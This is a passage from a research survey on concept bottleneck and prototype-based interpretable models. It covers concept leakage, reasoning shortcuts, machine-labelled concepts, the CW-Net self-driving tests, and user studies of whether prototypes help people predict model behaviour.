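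Their experiments include two models that correctly predicted every concept and class in a set of computer-generated shapes. The models differed only in λ. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with λ = 0.1 remained perfect, while the model with λ = 0.01 fell to about 33% accuracy. Across eight data sets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

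A low λ is one cause of leakage. Missing concepts also increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and an output layer too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. A plain weighted sum cannot represent a rule such as "exactly one of these two concepts is present", so training distorts the concept scores until a weighted sum works. Making the output weights easier to read can therefore make the concept scores less trustworthy. PW-Net's hand-set weights carry a similar risk because they can shift an influence into the transformation network.

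Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single number, have even more room for leakage. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90% of the named bird concepts barely changed such a model's accuracy. These models often respond well to corrections, but they may do so without using the concepts as intended. For each concept, the model computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. If training includes corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the class into the vector that the correct answer selects. Parisini and colleagues found signs of this in two of five data sets, including CUB.

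A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two designs with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scores lowest because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. Its output does not depend on the concepts, which is worse for faithfulness than a leak.

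### Right outputs from the wrong concepts

A model can also use a concept that means something other than its name without any leakage. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the training data record only whether it should stop. The model could learn the two concepts the wrong way round:

| Scene | Model's "red light" | Model's "pedestrian" | Output |
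|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | Go |
| Red light only | No | Yes | Stop |
| Pedestrian only | Yes | No | Stop |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Stop |

Every output is right, so more data of the same kind would not reveal the swap. Rounding the scores would not help either, because they are already yes or no. But correcting a concept at run time becomes dangerous. At a red light with nobody on the road, the model outputs "yes" for pedestrian. If a person corrects this to "no", both concepts are "no" and the car drives through the red light.

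A few scenes with concept labels, each containing only one of the two hazards, would expose the swap. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) note that researchers first found such shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with logical rules, and later extended the finding to concept bottleneck models. The risk is greatest when concept labels are missing or poor, so it is a serious problem for attempts to reduce labelling.

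### Letting machines propose and label the concepts

People can ask a language model which features help to identify each class. A vision-language model, which compares images with text, then scores every training image for every feature, so nobody has to label the features by hand.

Using machine-made concepts instead of human-named ones can improve accuracy. In *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis*, Wan, Wang and Chen list 74.3% accuracy on birds for a model with machine-made concepts and 62.9% for a concept bottleneck model with the same small encoder.

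Debole and colleagues tested how well concepts keep their meaning when a machine labels the images instead of people. They kept the human lists of concepts, so their results don't cover machine-written lists. The table compares human labels with one common machine method, which labels each image by its similarity to the concept's description. Both measures in the table reach 1 for perfect predictions.

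| Task | Outputs, human labels | Outputs, machine labels | Concepts, human labels | Concepts, machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a red pill among coloured shapes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Tell men from women in photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Name the bird species | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The outputs became only slightly worse, but the concepts became far less accurate. An explanation such as "this is a man because he wears a necktie" is then of little use, because the "necktie" score often does not reflect whether a necktie is present.

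Leakage explains only part of this. Debole and colleagues' leakage measure rose from 0.18 with human labels to 0.64 with machine labels on the coloured shapes, but fell from 0.10 to 0.01 on the birds. The measure counts only information beyond what the true concepts provide, and the 112 true bird attributes already provide a lot. A model can therefore have low measured leakage even when its concepts mean the wrong things.

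Better labelling preserved more of the concepts' meaning. For one vision-language model that also locates features in the image, 97% of the bird attributes it reported were correct, and it found 90% of those present. The concept bottleneck model trained on its labels scored 0.79 for concepts and 0.60 for outputs.

Machine-written lists for the bird photographs can contain up to ten thousand concepts, some of which are irrelevant or impossible to see. Debole and colleagues suspect that long lists improve accuracy partly by letting more information through, regardless of what the concepts mean. Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments with random concepts support this.

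### Adding channels without names

Another remedy for an incomplete concept list is to add unnamed units that training can use freely. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete lists are normal in practice and that some leakage is then necessary. With only 22 named bird concepts, an independently trained model reached 47.6% accuracy. Adding 500 unnamed channels raised this to 73.3% and left accuracy on the named concepts about the same.

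Such models often fail to respond to corrections, because the unnamed channels already supply the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that penalizes output error when all the named concepts are set to their true values. This trains the model to use the corrected values together with the unnamed channels. The resulting model responded well to corrections. On average, about 4.3 of its five largest output weights for each species matched those of the model without unnamed channels, compared with only 2.0 when the loss term was left out. Two separately trained models without unnamed channels matched each other on about 4.5.

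Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a model without leakage offers, at best, the same partial explanation as one with leakage, and is much less accurate. That is a good argument for giving the named concepts a real role, but the largest weights do not show how much of the output the named concepts explain together. If five named concepts each add 2 points to a total and 500 unnamed channels each add 0.1, the named concepts have the largest individual effects but account for only 10 of the 60 points. Reporting their share of each total would show how partial the explanation is.

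The unnamed channels may not stay separate from the named concepts. In an artificial task with three unrelated concepts, Mahinpei and colleagues named two and left one channel free for the third. The free channel did not reliably learn the third concept and sometimes carried information about the other two. Koh and colleagues warn that such a side channel also interferes with correction, since it may still carry information about a concept that a person has just changed.

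### Attaching names to prototypes

Wan and colleagues' model, SPANet, combines learned prototypes with named concepts. It learns prototypes of image patches much as ProtoPNet does, but its encoder places images and text in the same vector space. After training, each prototype is named after a nearby concept in that space. An explanation can then highlight part of a Parakeet Auklet and label it "black nape".

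SPANet is fairly accurate. With its best encoder, it classifies 87.2% of the birds correctly, compared with 89.4% for the same encoder without prototypes. On cars, both reach 93.7%. People supplied captions and concept labels for the birds, while GPT-4 wrote the captions and 20 concepts for the cars.

SPANet computes the class from distances between patches and prototypes, without using the prototypes' names, so replacing "black nape" with "red tail" would leave the output unchanged. Training on the concept labels does shape the encoder, but a prototype's name can still be wrong. Wan and colleagues show prototypes named "blue forehead" and "multi-color tail" that lie on other parts of the bird. A concept bottleneck model's score may also fail to match its name, but training at least penalises mismatches between that score and the concept's labels.

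Wan and colleagues asked 15 people which of several explanations they found most convincing. They chose SPANet's 33% of the time without names and 43% of the time with simple names such as "color: black". ProtoPNet's figures were 36% and 37%. When the names also mentioned body parts, some of them wrongly, SPANet's share fell by about 10 percentage points. So people noticed some errors, though the study measured how convincing they found the explanations, not whether the explanations were true.

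### Named concepts in a real self-driving car

Kenny and colleagues tested named concepts on the road with CW-Net, a wrapper around an experimental planner from the company Motional. CW-Net computes each possible path's reward from concept scores. The concepts describe types of driving scene, such as "close to another vehicle", defined as within three metres. Kenny and colleagues trained CW-Net both to predict these labels and to choose the same path as the original planner.

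CW-Net drove about as well as the original planner, but its concept scores were unreliable, with an average accuracy of 54%, precision of 23% and recall of 77%. It detected most real instances of a concept, but most of its detections were false. Precision was 20% for "approaching stopped vehicle", 10% for "close to another vehicle" and 0% for "close to cyclist".

CW-Net is still faithful by construction. If the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rises and the car brakes, that score entered the calculation, even if the road is empty. But with a precision of 20%, nobody can be sure what the score measures. It might rise in many scenes where human drivers slow down.

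The scores probably also leak. CW-Net seems to have chosen the same path as the original planner about 94% of the time, from more than 140 candidates. One version had three labels for steering, two for speed and three yes-or-no concepts, which allow only 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 combinations, so the labels alone could not distinguish all the candidates. The scores must carry finer information about each path than the labels do, though Kenny and colleagues did not measure how much.

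They describe three situations from tests on a closed course or private lot:

- **Parked cars:** The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up zone, and the safety driver blamed the zone. The display showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car set off again.
- **A traffic cone:** The car stopped beside a cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The score for "approaching stopped vehicle" had risen just before, although no vehicle was there. After the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place with a similar rise in the score.
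- **A cyclist:** The car always stopped safely, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and switched on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner lacked suitable input about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

The evidence from these cases varies in strength. In the first, the researchers used a version in which the original planner drove and the concepts were only displayed, so the score could not have caused the stop. The second test ruled out the cone, but it did not show what had raised the score. In the third, the driver's caution was justified, but the cyclist concept was so unreliable that, without the later investigation, a low score would have been weak evidence.

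Kenny and colleagues argue that poor concept scores can be useful because they show what a planner has failed to learn. The cyclist case supports this, but a poor score could also mean that the planner encodes cyclists in a way the concept layer does not detect.

An online study tested whether other people would react as the driver did. Its 120 participants watched videos of the three situations. One group read CW-Net's explanation, and the other read only that the car had learned from human drivers. Participants then rated their agreement with the driver's first, mistaken belief on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it.

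The study originally included a fourth situation, in which the car braked for no visible reason and the explanation again pointed to a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues left it out after discovering that a fault in the path generator, not the concept, had caused the braking. The explanation significantly shifted people's ratings in that case too, although it named the wrong cause.

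## Which prototypes help people predict what a model will do?

No study seems to have directly tested whether people predict a model better from human-specified prototypes or from learned ones. Studies of driving agents suggest that both kinds can help people anticipate failures, but these studies compared prototypes with other explanations or with no explanation. Studies of image classifiers used only learned prototypes. In the largest, people accepted most of the pictures but usually disagreed that a prototype looked like the part the model had matched it to.

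### Liking, similarity and prediction

Two of the wrappers imagined earlier for the power station show why these outcomes differ. Both display the same "charge" prototype, but one responds to the price and the other to the sunshine. If researchers asked an operator whether the prototype is a good example of when to charge, the answer would be a preference, and it would be the same for both models because the operator sees the same prototype.

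Next, the researchers ask whether a night with cheap electricity and a half-full battery resembles the prototype. The operator again gives the same answer for both models, although one scores that night high and the other scores it low. The same answer can be right for one model and wrong for the other only when the researchers ask whether the model will charge the battery that night. Prediction therefore bears on faithfulness, unlike liking or perceived similarity, because the correct answer depends on what the model uses.

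Simulatability is the ability to predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes it as a special case of faithfulness, while *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) treats it as a measure of usefulness. Usefulness is the safer reading because people can predict correctly without using the explanation, as when they expect a car to turn left in a left-hand bend.

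A prediction test can show that an explanation helps only if it compares people who saw the explanation with people who did not, or if participants have no other information to rely on. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) takes the second approach. It uses a task in which neither expertise nor visual intuition helps, so participants who beat chance must have learned something about the model's rule.

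### Predicting a driving agent

*Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, the original PW-Net paper, reports in its abstract that PW-Nets "supported better trust calibration and task performance" in a user study than standard interpretability methods and black boxes. Trust is well calibrated when people rely on an agent that is about to succeed and distrust one that is about to fail. The abstract mentions no comparison with learned prototypes, so the result supports using prototypes as explanations but does not show whether human-specified or learned ones help more.

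Vamshi and Yang tested automatically selected prototypes in Car Racing with two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototypes. The other read that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available. Both groups then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the car would drive safely in each of the same 20 scenes. The agent handled all ten scenes from the standard game but failed in the other ten, which had new types of road and red obstacles.

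The two groups gave similar ratings in the standard scenes. In the unfamiliar scenes, the group with prototypes gave more accurate ratings, while the group without them tended to overestimate safety. The prototypes therefore did not make people more cautious in every scene. Vamshi and Yang plot the ratings but mention no significance test.

This result is hard to interpret because every familiar scene was safe and every unfamiliar one was unsafe. A participant who distrusted any road that looked new would have been right all 20 times. Pictures of ordinary track make it easier to notice that a road looks new, but randomly chosen frames from the standard game might have helped just as much, and the study had no group that saw such frames.

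It is also unclear which agent participants were predicting. Vamshi and Yang write that they evaluated the pretrained black box in both kinds of scene for the study. If the recorded failures were the black box's, the result provides little evidence about whether the prototypes explain the wrapper's own actions.

Vamshi and Yang compared human-chosen and automatically selected prototypes only in a separate task, in which participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture represented its action. Participants rated the two kinds about equally for accelerating and slightly preferred the human-chosen pictures for the other actions. Vamshi and Yang call the differences marginal and conclude that their method is comparably interpretable.

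The ratings don't support a conclusion about prediction either way. People had picked the human-chosen frames because they looked like clear examples of each action, and unsurprisingly, other people liked them. Replacing the encoder or retraining the transformation networks also wouldn't change the ratings, because the pictures would stay the same. No group in this study predicted the car's behaviour from human-chosen prototypes.

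### Do the matched parts look alike to people?

Image classifiers have had more user studies. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, gave online workers three tasks using photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Workers judged whether a prototype's highlighted patch showed a relevant, identifying part of the subject, judged whether it looked like the patch the model had matched it to, and guessed which class the model had chosen. Two of the models tested, Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW, are variants of ProtoPNet.

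| Model | Prototype acceptable | Matched parts look alike | Model's output guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

There is little agreement among the three columns. People accepted nine in ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about a third of its matches. They liked ProtoPNet's pictures much less than TesNet's, yet were slightly better at predicting what ProtoPNet would do.

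A model can be accurate even when its prototypes are poor matches for the images. Davoodi and colleagues trained a TesNet with just one prototype for each of seven kinds of animal. It was right about 88% of the time, although its matches looked very dissimilar. To classify a photograph of a fox correctly, the model only has to place it closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if it is not close to any of them.

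An earlier paper, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), found a similar gap between people and models. It reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain images with heatmaps. For ProtoTree, people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). The paper found no significant agreement for ProtoPNet either, but the reported statistics imply that this test had only about ten data points, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship.

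### Predicting from pictures or from numbers

The high prediction rates in the table are largely due to how the prototypes were displayed. Davoodi and colleagues showed workers the ten highest-scoring prototypes for a photograph, each with its class number and a confidence relative to the top prototype, and told them to look at the class numbers. If seven of the ten prototypes, including those with the highest confidence, are labeled 12, a worker could reasonably guess 12 without looking at the pictures.

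Baniecki and Biecek's bird classifier with car prototypes could also pass this test if each car prototype were labeled with the class number of the right species. The test does show that people can follow the model's final sum. ProtoPool did badly, at 48.8%. Its species share prototypes, so each picture came with three class numbers instead of one.

The test also left out the hardest cases, because Davoodi and colleagues kept only photographs for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds met this condition, and even its top 100 prototypes reproduced 39%.

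*HIVE* showed participants a photograph with explanations for four candidate species and asked them to pick the correct one. It left out class names and similarity scores, so participants had to rely on the pictures. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. The study used only photographs that these two models had classified correctly, so the correct species was also the model's prediction.

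ProtoPNet's 54.5% in one study and 96.0% in the other suggest that the displayed numbers account for much of people's success at predicting the model's output. The studies also differ in other ways, so the gap is not an exact measure of the numbers' effect. Simplified displays may also have lowered the prototype models' results in *HIVE*. Participants judged only the last two branching points of the ProtoTree, because people in pilot studies had found the complete path overwhelming.

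GradCAM, a heatmap method that needs no prototypes, did better in this task than either prototype model, at 71.2%. It highlights the image regions that contributed to a prediction. The advantage that prototypes had over standard explanations in PW-Net's study of agents therefore doesn't automatically carry over to bird photographs.

Recognising what a prototype shows is easier than predicting what the model will do. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people to guess which of ten everyday classes a set of prototypes belonged to. Participants were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, but found only 27% and 20% of the individual prototypes completely useful. People can identify the class from a patch that contains a whole snowmobile without knowing which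 feature of the snowmobile raises the score.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People who can read a model's reasons should be able to notice when those reasons are bad. In another *HIVE* task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

| Model | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
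| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

If a model is right 80% of the time, then at these rates a prediction that a person finds convincing has about an 85% chance of being right for ProtoPNet and 81% for ProtoTree. Both figures are close to 80%, so the explanation barely helps people catch errors.

Participants valued explanations anyway, which shows why preference is a poor substitute for a test. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for them to choose it for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk task such as driving. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after learning how they had done.

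*EPIC* (2025) repeated this kind of test with a newer method that adds prototypes to trained classifiers. Participants recognised correct predictions significantly more often than chance. But a participant who accepted every prediction would recognise all the correct ones, so this result means little without the corresponding figure for wrong predictions.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compares four ways of explaining bird classifications in a pilot study with 33 people. The paper's own model encodes each part of the image separately, so the part shown to people cannot carry information from the rest of the image. With this model's explanations, participants most often named the true species and predicted the model's decision, and their confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. This fits the idea that more faithful explanations make a model easier to predict, though the models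 also differed in other ways.

Many recent studies still measure something other than how well people predict a model's behavior. *PiPS* (2026) collected 26 usable sets of ratings of explanation quality. *ProDG* (2026) asked people to rate similarity and to choose between the explanation that fitted an image and a random one. Michalski and colleagues asked users whether a prototype was consistent, and CW-Net's online study measured agreement with a driver's mistaken belief.

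*DisParQ* (2026) has a more useful task for testing prototypes. Each of its 120 participants saw pictures of one learned concept and a new image with four marked regions, then chose the region they thought the model matched to the concept. The model had identified all four regions, so finding the object in the picture was not enough to succeed. The task tests whether people can predict the model's comparison, before any class number or output weight is involved.

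### What a direct test would need

Car Racing would suit a direct comparison, because PW-Net drives equally well there with human-chosen and automatically selected examples. As in the experiment proposed for the power station, researchers would change only the prototypes. One group of participants could see frames chosen by several people, a second could see frames chosen by Vamshi and Yang's algorithm, and a third could see frames drawn at random. A fourth group would see no prototypes.

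Each set of frames needs its own trained wrapper, and the wrappers may act slightly differently. In scenes where all the wrappers take the same action, the correct answer would be the same for every group, so the groups would differ only in the pictures they see. Scenes where the wrappers disagree are also useful, because people who guess from common sense would give the same answer for every wrapper and could not be right about all of them.

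Participants should predict what the car will do, such as how hard it will brake, as well as whether it will be safe. The scenes should include strange-looking roads that the agent handles well and ordinary-looking ones where it fails. Half of each group could see the similarity scores and the other half only the pictures, to separate what people learn from each.

Researchers could also change a scene and ask participants to predict what the model will do, a task known as counterfactual simulation. Suppose the "brake" prototype shows a bend with a striped kerb. Participants would see the car brake in a similar bend, then predict whether it would still brake if the kerb were removed. Someone who thinks the prototype means "bend" will say yes, and will be wrong if the model responds to the kerb.

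Each group would need many more than 25 people. If participants varied as much as they did with ProtoPNet in *HIVE*, where the standard deviation was 30 percentage points, a study with two groups of 25 could reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 140 people per group. Language models could replace some participants at lower cost, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that they can make predictions without using the explanation, and those predictions would not show whether the prototypes help.
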